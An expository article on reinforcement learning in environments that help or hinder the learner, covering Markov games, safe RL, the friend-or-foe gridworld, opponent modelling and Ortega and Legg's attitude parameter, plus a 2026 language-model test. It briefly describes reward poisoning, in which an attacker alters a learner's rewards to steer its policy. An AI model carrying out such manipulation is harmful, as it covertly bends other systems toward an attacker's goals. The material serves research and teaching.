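# Incentives that make environments and other agents help or hinder a reinforcement learner

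## Learners, rewards and other agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Go and poker, and engineers apply it to robots and self-driving cars. The learner (the agent whose reward and safety are in question) is often affected by people or programs with their own goals. A self-driving car shares the road with other drivers, a trading program competes with rivals, and somebody chose the rewards and practice tasks for both. Any of these parties can make the learner's job easier or harder for their own reasons. The standard theory, however, assumes that the environment responds to each action by fixed rules and that nobody else gains or loses when the learner does well.

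### The loop and what it leaves out

The usual formal account is in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the learner observes a state $S_t$, which describes its situation, and chooses an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a number, the reward $R_{t+1}$, and finds itself in a new state $S_{t+1}$. One function fixes what can happen and how likely it is:

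$$p(s', r \mid s, a) = \Pr\{S_{t+1}=s',\ R_{t+1}=r \mid S_t=s,\ A_t=a\}.$$

The states, actions and rewards together with $p$ make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$. The return is the reward the learner collects from some step onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

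The learner's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return without knowing $p$, using the experience it gathers by acting.

Sutton and Barto describe a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery level, high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one, and on a low battery it can also recharge. The robot gets a reward of +1 for each can. Searching brings in more cans than waiting, but searching on a low battery sometimes drains it completely, and then someone has to rescue the robot, which gives it a reward of −3.

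The function $p$ does not depend on the policy, so a robot that always waits when its battery is low can expect the same number of cans from each wait as a robot that waits one time in ten. Now suppose that the office staff have noticed the robot's habits. Someone who wants it to succeed starts leaving cans at its usual waiting spot, while someone who fears for the cleaner's job clears them away. The reward for waiting now depends on how often the robot tends to wait, so no single function $p$ describes the office. The office has become a reactive environment, meaning that its behaviour depends on the learner's strategy as well as on the action the learner has just taken. A reactive environment is a friend if it reacts so as to raise the learner's reward and a foe if it reacts so as to lower it.

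The mere presence of other agents does not break the theory. If a colleague brings cans according to a fixed policy $\mu(b \mid s)$, the learner can average over what the colleague does,

$$p_\mu(s', r \mid s, a) = \sum_b \mu(b \mid s)\, p(s', r \mid s, a, b),$$

and it is back in an ordinary MDP with the colleague as part of the furniture. The trouble starts when the colleague adapts. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, call the classical framework inadequate for this case, because it assumes a stationary environment with no adaptive agents in it.

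The problem is easy to see in Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. After every step, it moves that estimate towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, identified two mistakes in running this rule among other agents as though the environment were passive. The estimate treats the value of an action as independent of what the others do, and the maximum no longer makes sense as the value of the next state because the other agents' choices also affect what happens there. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that the naive approach can still work tolerably well in practice, but outside some special settings it may never converge, and the usual convergence proofs no longer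 apply.

### Several agents, several rewards

The repair is to give every agent its own reward. A Markov game (also called a stochastic game) has a set of agents and a shared state. In each state all the agents act at once. The next state depends on all their actions together, and agent $i$ receives its own reward $R^i(s, a, s')$, where $a$ now lists everybody's actions. Agent $i$'s expected return is therefore a function of its own policy $\pi^i$ and of everyone else's, written $\pi^{-i}$:

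$$V^i_{\pi^i,\pi^{-i}}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R^i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

A Markov game with only one agent is a Markov decision process (MDP), and a Markov game with one state and one step is a matrix game, whose payoffs can be written in a table.

Games fall into three classes according to how the agents' rewards relate. In a zero-sum game, the rewards always add up to zero, so with two agents, one agent's gain is the other's loss. In a common-payoff game, all agents receive the same reward. In a general-sum game, neither relation holds.

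One small game illustrates all three. The learner and another agent simultaneously pick left or right, and the learner gets +1 if the picks match and −1 if they don't. The three versions of the game differ only in the other agent's rewards.

| Learner picks | Other picks | Learner's reward | Other's reward, zero-sum | Other's reward, common-payoff | Other's reward, general-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
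| left | left | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| left | right | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| right | left | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| right | right | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

In the general-sum version the other agent simply likes going left, whatever the learner does.

A mixed strategy chooses at random with set probabilities. Say the learner picks left with probability $x$ and the other agent with probability $y$. The learner's expected reward works out at

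$$U = (2x-1)(2y-1).$$

An agent's best response is a strategy that earns it the most, given the other agents' strategies. If $y$ is above one half, the learner's best response is always to go left. If $y$ is exactly one half, every strategy earns the learner 0, so every strategy is a best response. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which each strategy is a best response to the rest, so no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

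The zero-sum version has one equilibrium, in which both agents choose left or right at random with equal probability. The common-payoff version has three: both agents go left, both go right, or both choose at random with equal probability. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, find the same three equilibria in a similar coordination game. The random equilibrium is clearly poor because the two agents miss each other half the time. In the general-sum version, the other agent goes left, so the learner's best response is to go left too. The learner collects +1 because the other agent is predictable, even though that agent has no interest in whether the learner succeeds or fails.

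The minimax value is the most a player can secure on average whatever the others do:

$$\max_{\pi^1} \min_{\pi^2} U(\pi^1, \pi^2).$$

For the learner in the matching game, take any $x$ and let an opponent choose the worst $y$. The result is $-|2x-1|$, which is highest at $x = \tfrac12$, so the minimax value is 0. In two-player zero-sum games a minimax strategy also has nothing to fear from publicity. As Albrecht and his co-authors explain, a player can announce it in advance and lose nothing, because the order in which the two sides pick their policies makes no difference to the value. (Announcing the policy is not the same as announcing the coin toss. An opponent who sees the actual pick before moving wins every time.)

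If a teammate who knows $x$ replaces the opponent, the learner's expected reward becomes $+|2x-1|$. The more predictable the learner is, the more a teammate can help it or an opponent can hurt it. At $x = 1/2$ neither can change the expected reward, so the strategy that fully protects the learner from an opponent also prevents a teammate from helping it.

These ideas carry over unevenly to games with many states. For two-player zero-sum games with discounting, Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that a stationary equilibrium exists, meaning one in which each agent's strategy depends only on the current state. He also gave a method for computing its value, which Ozdaglar and colleagues describe. The method starts with any guess $v(s)$ for each state. It treats each state as a one-shot game whose payoffs are the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected guess for the next state, replaces $v(s)$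 with the minimax value of that game, and repeats. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to a unique solution. A 1964 result showed that general-sum games also have stationary equilibria, but one game can have several with different values for the same player, and Shapley's method has no counterpart there. Much of the clean theory therefore concerns games of pure conflict or pure common interest.

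### Regret

Equilibrium describes where play might come to rest. Regret scores how a learner actually did, by comparison with some alternative. Zhang and colleagues give the basic version, in which the alternative is the best single strategy the learner could have picked in hindsight and then stuck to. If the game repeats for $T$ rounds, the learner plays $a_t$ and the other agent plays $b_t$, this regret is

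$$\max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a, b_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t, b_t).$$

Suppose that over ten rounds of the matching game the other agent went right seven times and the learner matched it five times. The learner's total is 5 − 5 = 0. Going right every time would have earned 7 − 3 = 4, so the learner's regret is 4. An algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero as play goes on.

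The comparison keeps the other agent's ten moves the same whatever the learner does. But an opponent that watches the learner would not have gone right seven times if the learner had always gone right. It would have switched to left, and the learner's total could have been as low as −10. Policy regret, a stricter measure, accounts for how the environment would have reacted if the learner had played differently.

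### What "safe" adds

High reward is compatible with a great deal of damage along the way. Safe reinforcement learning is the part of the field that deals with this, and Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define its goal as maximising cumulative reward while satisfying safety constraints during training and deployment. The usual formalism adds cost functions $c_i$ to the MDP, for instance a cost of 1 whenever the can robot needs rescuing, and sets a limit $d_i$ on each expected total:

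$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i,$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $J_{c_i}$ the expected total of cost $i$. Because this limits an average, it permits the occasional disaster. If an accident costs 1 and ends the episode, then with no discounting a limit of 0.1 allows an accident in one episode out of ten. Stricter versions require the limit to hold at every step, as for a motor that burns out the first time it exceeds its maximum torque. The chapter on safety in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers both budgets of this sort and hard constraints.

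The timing of the limit matters as much as its strictness. A robot may break nine vases while learning to avoid them, then operate safely from then on. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents a set of small test environments, treats safe exploration as a separate problem, which it defines as building agents that respect safety constraints during initial learning as well as in normal operation.

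Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish reinforcement learning with cost limits from robust reinforcement learning, which deals with uncertain models and adversarial disturbances, often by planning for the worst case. The two problems are formulated differently, but they overlap when an adversary can change the environment. The expected cost $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ is an average over the environment's transition probabilities. If an adversary can shift those probabilities, for example by blocking the charging dock, a policy that met its cost limit can later exceed it without changing. When other agents can react, a safety guarantee for the learner therefore needs to include the assumptions it depends on about their behavior.

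### Where help and hindrance come from

The most common source of hostility toward a learner is another agent's payoffs. In the matching game, the opponent earns +1 from a mismatch, and the learner's loss is a by-product. If the opponent's column of the table were changed to reward matches instead, the same agent, reasoning in the same way, would become a teammate. Anyone who knows the payoffs therefore has a fair chance of predicting this kind of hostility, and anyone who can change them may be able to remove it. An incentive designer is a party that changes other agents' payoffs to change their behavior.

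Someone may also change the learner's environment on purpose. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* always places the reward computation outside the agent, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. But others may still be able to change it. In reward poisoning, an attacker alters the rewards a learner sees so that it adopts a policy the attacker wants. A well-meaning teacher can steer a learner in the same way. In either case, the altered environment can still be an ordinary MDP, with fixed probabilities and no visible opponent, so the learner can solve it correctly and end up with a policy that serves someone else.

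An environment designer, who may be a person or another program, chooses a learner's training environments to suit some objective. Zhang and colleagues describe how researchers model uncertainty about the world as a fictitious opponent who always works against the learner. At the equilibrium of this zero-sum game, the learner's policy has the best worst-case return. The opponent is a foe by any definition based on reward during training, but the person who added it may well be trying to help the learner.

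A learner rarely knows in advance which of these it is dealing with, and it can't work this out from its own reward function. In the matching game, the learner's rewards are the same in all three versions. Shoham and his co-authors discuss Michael Littman's Friend-or-Foe Q-learning algorithm, which amounts to two separate rules. The Friend rule values a state by the best outcome that all the agents could reach together, which is +1 in the matching game, while the Foe rule uses the minimax value, which is 0. Each rule has convergence results for its own class of games, but Shoham and his co-authors note that it is hard to verify at the outset whether a game belongs to that class.

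Fictitious play, an older procedure, requires no such label. Each agent assumes that the other draws its moves from a fixed distribution, estimates that distribution from past frequencies, and plays a best response to it. The estimates converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and in common-payoff games if every agent follows the procedure. But a foe does not have to follow it, and an opponent who knows the rule, including how it breaks ties, can predict the learner's next pick in the matching game and avoid it every round.

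Shoham and colleagues argued that the most useful question for artificial intelligence is which learning strategy is best for a given agent against a fixed class of other agents. Answering this requires someone to specify that class first. Leike and colleagues posed a harder problem, in which a learner must detect whether the intentions around it are friendly or adversarial, and adapt to them, without being told which to expect. They built a gridworld for this problem with a friend, a foe and a neutral version.

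## A test environment with a helper, an opponent and chance

Leike and colleagues built a gridworld for this problem, called the friend or foe environment. It has three rooms, each with two closed boxes, one of which holds a reward. The learner starts in one of the rooms and walks to the box it predicts holds the reward. In the green room, a program that acts as a friend chooses which box holds the reward. In the red room, a program that acts as a foe chooses, and in the white room the choice is random.

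The learner moves one cell at a time and loses 1 point per step. An episode (one attempt from start to finish) lasts at most 100 steps. In some of the suite's other gridworlds, the researchers score the learner on something that its visible reward leaves out, such as whether it pushed a box into a corner it can't be moved out of. Here they score it only on the visible reward, so a learner that does badly in the red room is failing at what its training rewards.

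### How the friend and the foe predict

Both programs predict the learner's next choice from its earlier ones, using a version of fictitious play with exponential smoothing. This gives recent choices more weight, instead of counting all past choices equally as ordinary fictitious play does. Leike and colleagues named the method without writing out the rule. *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2018) gives a rule for its own version of the experiment.

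The program keeps two numbers, $p_1$ and $p_2$, which estimate how likely the learner is to open box 1 and box 2. Both start at 0.5. After each episode the program updates them:

$$(p_1, p_2) \leftarrow \alpha\,(p_1, p_2) + (1-\alpha)\,(a_1, a_2), \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1,$$

where $(a_1, a_2)$ is $(1,0)$ if the learner opened box 1 and $(0,1)$ if it opened box 2. The latest choice has weight $1-\alpha$, the one before it $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, the one before that $\alpha^2(1-\alpha)$, and so on. The foe puts the next reward in the box with the lower estimate. The friend uses the box with the higher one.

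If $\alpha = 0.8$ and the learner opens box 1 three times in a row, the estimate $p_1$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.68 and then 0.744, and the foe puts the next reward in box 2. If the learner then switches to box 2, it wins, and $p_1$ falls to 0.595. That is still above 0.5, so the foe puts the next reward in box 2 again. A second win there lowers $p_1$ to 0.476, and the foe moves the reward to box 1.

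The learner needs a different habit in each room. In the green room it should pick either box and stick to it, which makes the friend's prediction easy. In the red room, Leike and colleagues say, it must randomise. The white room is a two-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines: the learner tries both boxes and settles on whichever pays more often. (If the two boxes pay equally often, it doesn't matter what the learner does.)

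### What different policies earn

If the friend and the foe have both worked out which box the learner prefers, the green and red rooms are the common-payoff and zero-sum versions of the matching game. A learner with a fixed policy then finds the reward this often:

| Learner's fixed policy | Friend | Chance, at even odds | Foe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same box | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| One box 95% of the time | 95% | 50% | 5% |
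| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In every row the friend and foe figures add up to 100%, so a learner that is equally likely to face either, and can't tell which, averages 50% whatever fixed policy it follows. If it could tell, it could average 75% by always choosing the same box with the friend and flipping a coin against the foe.

The smoothed predictor is less accurate than the table assumes, because a few unusual choices can skew its predictions. If $\alpha$ is below one half, the latest choice outweighs all the earlier ones combined, so the program predicts that the learner will repeat its last choice. A learner with a 95/5 split then beats the foe whenever its choice differs from the previous one, which happens 9.5% of the time ($2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05$). With the friend, the same errors cut the learner's success rate from 95% to 90.5%.

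A real learner also changes its policy as it loses. If a Q-learner keeps opening box 1 in the red room and losing, its estimate of box 1's value falls until box 2 looks better, and it switches. It may win a few times before the foe's estimate catches up, then lose until it switches back. It should do better than the 0% in the table, but nothing in the learning rule makes it reach 50%. In his doctoral thesis, *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Gallego Alcalá (2021) ran such a learner against the smoothed foe, with a reward of +50 for the right box and −50 for the wrong one. Its average reward was close to −20, which means it found the right box about 30% of the time.

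### Deep learning agents in 2017

Leike and colleagues tested two then-recent algorithms, Rainbow and A2C. Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning, uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves. A2C trains a network that gives a probability for each action, so it can learn to choose randomly between actions. The researchers trained both for a million steps from 20 random starting points and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was sometimes unstable. The reported averages therefore somewhat overstate how well the algorithms performed.

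Both algorithms did well in the green room, where most runs reached the best behaviour. Rainbow also did well in the white room in most runs. In the red room, it found an odd substitute for randomising its choice of box. It walked up into a wall and kept bumping into it until one of its random moves took it left or right. This worked reasonably well early in training, when random moves were common, but stopped working as the researchers reduced the rate of random moves from 100% to 1% over the first 900,000 steps. At 1%, if all four directions are equally likely, a sideways move comes up once in 200 steps on average, and the episode ends after 100 steps.

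A2C learned a random policy and came close to the best result in all three rooms. The researchers gave it a bonus for unpredictable behaviour but reduced this to zero or nearly zero by halfway through training. The bonus alone can't explain the randomness, since the same algorithm learned predictable behaviour in the green room.

Leike and colleagues compared the agents with the best stationary policy, meaning the best policy that plays the same way in every episode. They chose this standard because the friend and the foe remember past episodes, but the learner can't observe that memory and neither agent's network had any memory of its own. In the red room, the best stationary policy is to choose by coin flip. A2C matched this policy but never gained an advantage over the foe.

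The researchers trained each agent separately in each room, so the experiment did not test whether an agent could tell a friend from a foe on arrival. They required one algorithm to work in all three rooms and noted that bandit algorithms that handle both random and adversarial rewards had no counterpart in general reinforcement learning.

### Learning with a model of the opponent

Gallego and his co-authors gave the learner an explicit model of its opponent in a framework they call a threatened Markov decision process. It extends an ordinary MDP with a set of opponent actions $b$, rewards and next states that depend on both sides' actions, and a belief $p_A(b \mid s)$, the probability that the learner assigns to each opponent action in state $s$. Unlike a Markov game, it describes the problem only from the learner's side. The learner does not need to know the opponent's rewards or assume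 that the opponent plays an equilibrium.

The learner's estimates now cover pairs of actions. With a learning rate $\eta$, the update is

$$Q(s,a,b) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a,b) + \eta\Big(r(s,a,b) + \gamma \max_{a'} \sum_{b'} p_A(b' \mid s')\,Q(s',a',b')\Big).$$

The learner averages $Q(s,a,b)$ over its belief about $b$ and takes the action with the highest average, again with occasional random moves. In the red room, $b$ is the box that the foe fills. The learner finds out $b$ after each choice, because an empty box means the reward was in the other one.

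Gallego and colleagues proved that this update is a contraction. If $\mathcal{H}$ is the averaged form of the update and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are any two tables of estimates, then

$$\|\mathcal{H}q_1 - \mathcal{H}q_2\|_\infty \le \gamma\,\|q_1 - q_2\|_\infty,$$

where the norm is the largest gap between matching entries. The immediate rewards cancel. Averaging over $p_A$ cannot widen the largest gap, nor can taking the maximum over $a'$, and the factor $\gamma$ shrinks what remains. As with Shapley's method, repeated updates therefore lead to a single answer. But the proof uses the same $p_A$ for both tables, and it says nothing about a belief that keeps moving because the opponent is reacting to the learner. In the red room the belief does keep moving, so the case for the method there rests on experiments.

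The belief has to come from somewhere, and the researchers used level-k reasoning, an idea from behavioural game theory. A level-0 opponent acts without regard to the learner. A level-1 learner assumes it faces such an opponent and predicts it from the frequencies of its past actions. A level-2 learner assumes that its opponent is a level-1 learner, so it keeps a second table of estimates for the opponent's side. In each round it:

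1. observes both actions and updates its estimate of what each action is worth to the opponent;
2. uses that estimate to predict the opponent's next action;
3. updates its own table with the prediction as $p_A$.

Higher levels repeat the construction, and the cost in time and memory grows in proportion to the level.

Gallego and colleagues first tested the red room without the walking, leaving a choice between two boxes worth +50 and −50, so choosing at random would average 0. The level-1 agent discounted older observations by a factor of 0.8 per round, so roughly the last five placements counted. Over 5,000 episodes in the thesis, it settled at a reward of about 0. The level-2 agent earned about 40 out of 50, so it chose the right box about 90% of the time. The agents initially chose at random one time in ten. At that rate, even an agent with perfect predictions would average 45, because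 half of its random choices would be wrong.

The level-2 agent wrongly modelled the foe as a Q-learner whose rewards were the exact opposite of its own. The real foe had no rewards and only smoothed past choices. The error did little harm, because both foes tend to fill the box that the learner has chosen less often lately. Changing the size of the assumed rewards made no qualitative difference.

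The results still held when Gallego Alcalá restored the walking. The ordinary Q-learner did even worse, since its steps now also reduced its reward. The level-2 agent's average depended mainly on how often it moved at random at the start. When it started at a rate of 50%, it earned about 15 or 16. Starting at 10% gave 41 to 43, and starting at 1% gave 46 to 49, across learning rates from 0.01 to 0.5.

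Modelling the other player also helped when that player was not an opponent. In the stag hunt, a game in which two players do best by cooperating but each can play safe alone, two ordinary Q-learners drifted between the cooperative and the safe equilibrium. When one of them modelled how often the other made each choice, both settled on cooperation. In another game, the learner faced a player using tit for tat, which copies the learner's previous move. A learner with no memory of the last round ended up in mutual defection, while one that remembered it learned to cooperate.

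### Outguessing the foe

An agent can earn 40 out of 50 in a room where the prescribed behaviour earns 0, because the foe places the reward using a deterministic function of the agent's past choices. An agent that remembers those choices can compute where the reward is.

A learner that alternates between the boxes wins every episode after the first, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so it doesn't need to know $\alpha$. Let $d = p_1 - \tfrac12$. Opening box 1 changes $d$ to $\alpha d + \tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}$, and opening box 2 changes it to $\alpha d - \tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}$. The first choice takes $|d|$ from 0 to $\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}$, and the foe then fills the other box. If the learner opens that box, $d$ changes sign because $\alpha|d|$ is smaller than $\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}$, and its new size is again at most $\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}$. The foe therefore puts the next reward in the first box, and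 the same argument applies. With $\alpha = 0.8$, for example, $p_1$ goes 0.6, 0.48, 0.584, 0.467, crossing one half each time.

A true minimax opponent would prevent this by placing the reward with a coin flip, which would hold the learner to 50% whatever it did. Alternation also does very badly against a slightly better opponent, which could spot the pattern and keep the learner at 0%. A learner that chooses by coin flip gives up the chance to exploit a weak opponent, but it guarantees itself the minimax value, a 50% success rate.

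Gallego Alcalá's experiments with stronger opponents support this. When he made the adversary a level-2 learner too, both sides ended up choosing each box half the time and earned 0. A level-3 learner exploited the level-2 adversary but failed to exploit a level-1 adversary, because it predicted a more sophisticated opponent than the one it faced. Adding levels makes an agent better only against opponents exactly one level down, so it does not make the agent safer in general.

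His remedy was to use several opponent models at once. The learner keeps a count for each model, adds one whenever that model predicts the opponent's actual move, and treats the counts as relative probabilities. In a test with level-1 and level-2 models, the learner gave most of the probability to the correct one. The mixture also earned positive rewards against the smoothed foe, which neither model describes exactly.

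This is a kind of recognition, but it concerns how the opponent reasons. The red-room agents assumed that the opponent was hostile, with rewards opposite to their own, and Gallego Alcalá tested them only against adversaries. Adding a friend to the list of candidate models looks straightforward, and it would bring the method much closer to the question that Leike and colleagues asked. The rooms contain only a committed friend, a committed foe and pure chance. An attitude parameter would allow for degrees of friendliness and hostility. It is a number whose sign separates friend from foe and whose size gives the strength of the reaction.

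### Language models in a text version

In June 2026, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) reused the environment to test language models in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They converted the gridworlds to text and ran four models from 2025 on them without further training. Each model played 100 episodes of at most 50 steps, spread over five random seeds. The prompt contained the current grid, the four possible moves and the last four steps. Çağatan and Zhao left out any mention of rewards, goals, friends or foes to avoid prompting the models to recall a published test.

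The paper estimates the maximum score at about 40, based on the 2017 results. The last column below is reconstructed from the published scores.

| Model | Mean score | Spread between seeds (standard deviation) | Right boxes per 100 episodes, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.3 | 4.8 | 54 |
| GPT-5-mini | 32.5 | 4.6 | 73 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 27.7 | 2.4 | about 65 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 38.4 | 2.2 | 85 |

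The reconstruction works because the scores for individual seeds fit a simple pattern, in which the right box adds 50 points, the wrong box adds none, and the walk usually subtracts four or five. In one seed, Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 40.90 with a standard deviation of 14.97. If it found the right box in 18 of 20 episodes and took about four steps each time, its average would be $0.9 \times 50 - 4.1 = 40.9$ and its standard deviation about $50\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 15$. Under the same pattern, a model that always found the right box would average about 46, so 40 is not the highest possible average.

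Çağatan and Zhao describe these results as strong overall performance. Their appendices break the scores down by seed but not by room, and the pooled score cannot show that a model recognised a foe and randomised. Suppose the three rooms come up equally often, with even odds in the white room and accurate prediction in the other two. A model that always opens the same box finds the reward in 100%, 50% and 0% of episodes in the three rooms, while a model that always flips a coin finds it in 50% of episodes in each. Both would score about 21, close to GPT-4.1-mini's result, although the foe always beats the first model and can do no better than chance against the second.

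The higher scores aren't good evidence of randomising either. Under the same assumptions, a model that sticks to one box with the friend and flips a coin against the foe would find the reward in two thirds of episodes, for a score of about 29. Such a model could reach GPT-5-mini's 73 out of 100 by luck, but would be unlikely to reach 85. A model would need to outguess the foe nearly every time to average even 83%.

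Outguessing seems unlikely, since four steps of history cover little more than the current walk to a box, and the prompt did not include the models' earlier choices or whether those had been rewarded. Perhaps the rooms did not come up equally often. Or the friend and the foe may have started each episode with blank estimates, in which case a fixed rule for breaking ties would put the reward in the same place every time. The published scores are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

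To show that a model had recognised a foe, a test would have to let it remember earlier episodes and record its choices in order, separately for each room. An even split between the boxes in the red room would not be enough by itself, because a model that alternates also splits its choices evenly. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (2018) called the ability to discover whether an environment is a friend or a foe "poorly understood", and the 2026 scores add little to that understanding.

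## Measuring how friendly or hostile an environment is

*Modeling Friends and Foes*, by Pedro Ortega and Shane Legg of DeepMind, gives an exact mathematical definition of the attitude parameter, β. It is positive for a friend, negative for a foe and zero for an environment that doesn't react to the learner's strategy.

### Reacting to a private strategy

Ortega and Legg start with four two-armed bandits, A to D. In each of 1,000 rounds, a bandit hides a reward behind one of its arms, and the learner wins it by pulling that arm. The learner either flips a fair coin before every pull or follows a fixed schedule that pulls each arm 500 times. Both strategies pull each arm about half the time, so the learner wins the same amount on average with either one if the bandit doesn't react to its strategy. This is what happens with bandit A. With the fixed schedule, the learner wins more from bandit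 B than it does with coin flips, less from bandit C, and less still from bandit D.

Bandits B, C and D behave as if they knew the learner's private strategy, perhaps from long experience or spying. As in the matching game, a predictable learner gets more reward with a friend (B) and less with a foe (C or D).

The environment also has default behaviour. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the other player has a usual mix of the three moves and can depart from it only by a limited amount. If the learner mostly plays scissors, a friend shifts towards paper and a foe shifts towards rock. An indifferent player keeps to its usual mix.

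### The objective and its equilibrium

The formal version is a game with a single round. The learner picks an action $x$, the environment picks a move $z$, and the learner's reward is $U(x,z)$. Each side has a baseline strategy, written $Q(X)$ for the learner and $Q(Z)$ for the environment, which it plays if it knows nothing about the other side. (This $Q$ has nothing to do with Q-learning.) The strategies they actually play are $P(X)$ and $P(Z)$. Both sides care about one quantity:

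$$J = \mathbb{E}[U(X,Z)] - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(X)\,\|\,Q(X)\big) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(Z)\,\|\,Q(Z)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum P\log(P/Q)$, measures how far a strategy has moved from its baseline. It is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise.

The learner maximises $J$. If β is positive, the environment also maximises $J$, and the last term penalises it for leaving its baseline. If β is negative, the environment minimises $J$, and the last term still penalises departures because it adds to $J$. The penalty is weak when |β| is large, and so strong when β is close to zero that the environment stays at its baseline. The parameter α does the same for the learner. At α = 0 the learner can't leave its baseline, and as α grows its behaviour approaches an ordinary best response.

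To find the environment's best response, hold $P(X)$ fixed and let $U(z)=\sum_x P(x)U(x,z)$, the learner's expected reward if the environment makes move $z$. Setting the derivative of $J$ with respect to $P(z)$ to zero, with a multiplier λ to make the probabilities add up to one, gives

$$U(z) - \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}+1\Big)+\lambda = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(z)=\frac{Q(z)\,e^{\beta U(z)}}{N_Z}.$$

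Here $N_Z$ is the sum of the numerators over all moves. The same formula covers friends and foes, since a positive β gives more weight to moves that are good for the learner and a negative β gives more weight to moves that are bad for it. By the same steps, the learner's best response is $P(x)=Q(x)e^{\alpha U(x)}/N_X$, where $U(x)=\sum_z P(z)U(x,z)$.

Substituting the environment's best response into $J$ reduces the terms that involve the environment to $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_z Q(z)e^{\beta U(z)}$. Ortega and Lee (2014) point out in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that an expression of this form approaches the maximum of $U$ as β goes to plus infinity, its baseline average as β goes to zero, and its minimum as β goes to minus infinity. The Friend and Foe rules described earlier are therefore the two ends of this scale, with the ordinary assumption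 of an indifferent environment in the middle.

Ortega and Legg prove that the game always has at least one equilibrium. The two best-response formulas together form a continuous map from the set of strategy pairs into itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that such a map leaves at least one pair unchanged. They also prove an indifference result. For every move that the environment might make at equilibrium, the net payoff

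$$J_Z(z)=\beta\,U(z)-\log\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

is the same, and a matching result holds for the learner's actions. Taking logarithms of the best response shows why, because $J_Z(z)$ comes out as $\log N_Z$ for every $z$.

With a foe, $J$ is concave in the learner's strategy and convex in the environment's. The minimax theorem then applies, so the order in which the two sides choose doesn't affect the value of $J$. The theorem doesn't cover games with a friend, which can have several equilibria of different quality.

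To compute an equilibrium, Ortega and Legg first considered ordinary gradient steps on $J$ but found them numerically brittle, especially with α or β near zero. Their algorithm works with logarithms of probabilities instead. Starting from $L(x)=\log Q(x)$ and $L(z)=\log Q(z)$, it repeats these steps with a small learning rate η:

1. It moves the learner's values part of the way to the best response, $L(x)\leftarrow(1-\eta)L(x)+\eta\big(\log Q(x)+\alpha\sum_z P(z)U(x,z)\big)$.
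2. It turns them into probabilities, with $P(x)$ proportional to $e^{L(x)}$.
3. It does the same for the environment, using β and the learner's new strategy.

The rate can stay constant if it is small enough, or it can shrink on a schedule in which the rates add up to infinity but their squares do not.

The KL terms can also be interpreted as measuring spying. Suppose both players see some background information $D$ before they choose, and each player's baseline is the average of the strategies it would adopt for different values of $D$. Averaged over $D$, the environment's KL term is the mutual information between its move and $D$, which is the number of bits of $D$ that the environment uses in choosing its move. Under this interpretation, β sets the environment's penalty for each bit.

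### The two-armed bandits worked through

In the bandit experiment, the learner gets 1 if it pulls the arm with the reward and 0 otherwise. All four bandits have the baseline (0.4, 0.6), which slightly favours arm 2. Ortega and Legg set α to 0, so the learner kept to its chosen strategy and only the bandit could react.

Take bandit B, with β = 1, and a learner whose schedule says to pull arm 1. The learner's expected reward is 1 if the bandit fills arm 1 and 0 if it fills arm 2, so the bandit fills arm 1 with probability

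$$\frac{0.4\,e^{1}}{0.4\,e^{1}+0.6\,e^{0}}=\frac{1.087}{1.687}=0.644.$$

If the schedule selects arm 2, the same calculation gives $0.6e/(0.6e+0.4)=0.803$. A schedule that uses both arms equally earns the average of the two results, 0.72. A learner that flips a coin gives the bandit $U(z)=0.5$ for both arms, so the exponential factors cancel, the bandit stays at its baseline, and the learner earns $0.5\times0.4+0.5\times0.6=0.5$. The values for the other bandits are calculated in the same way.

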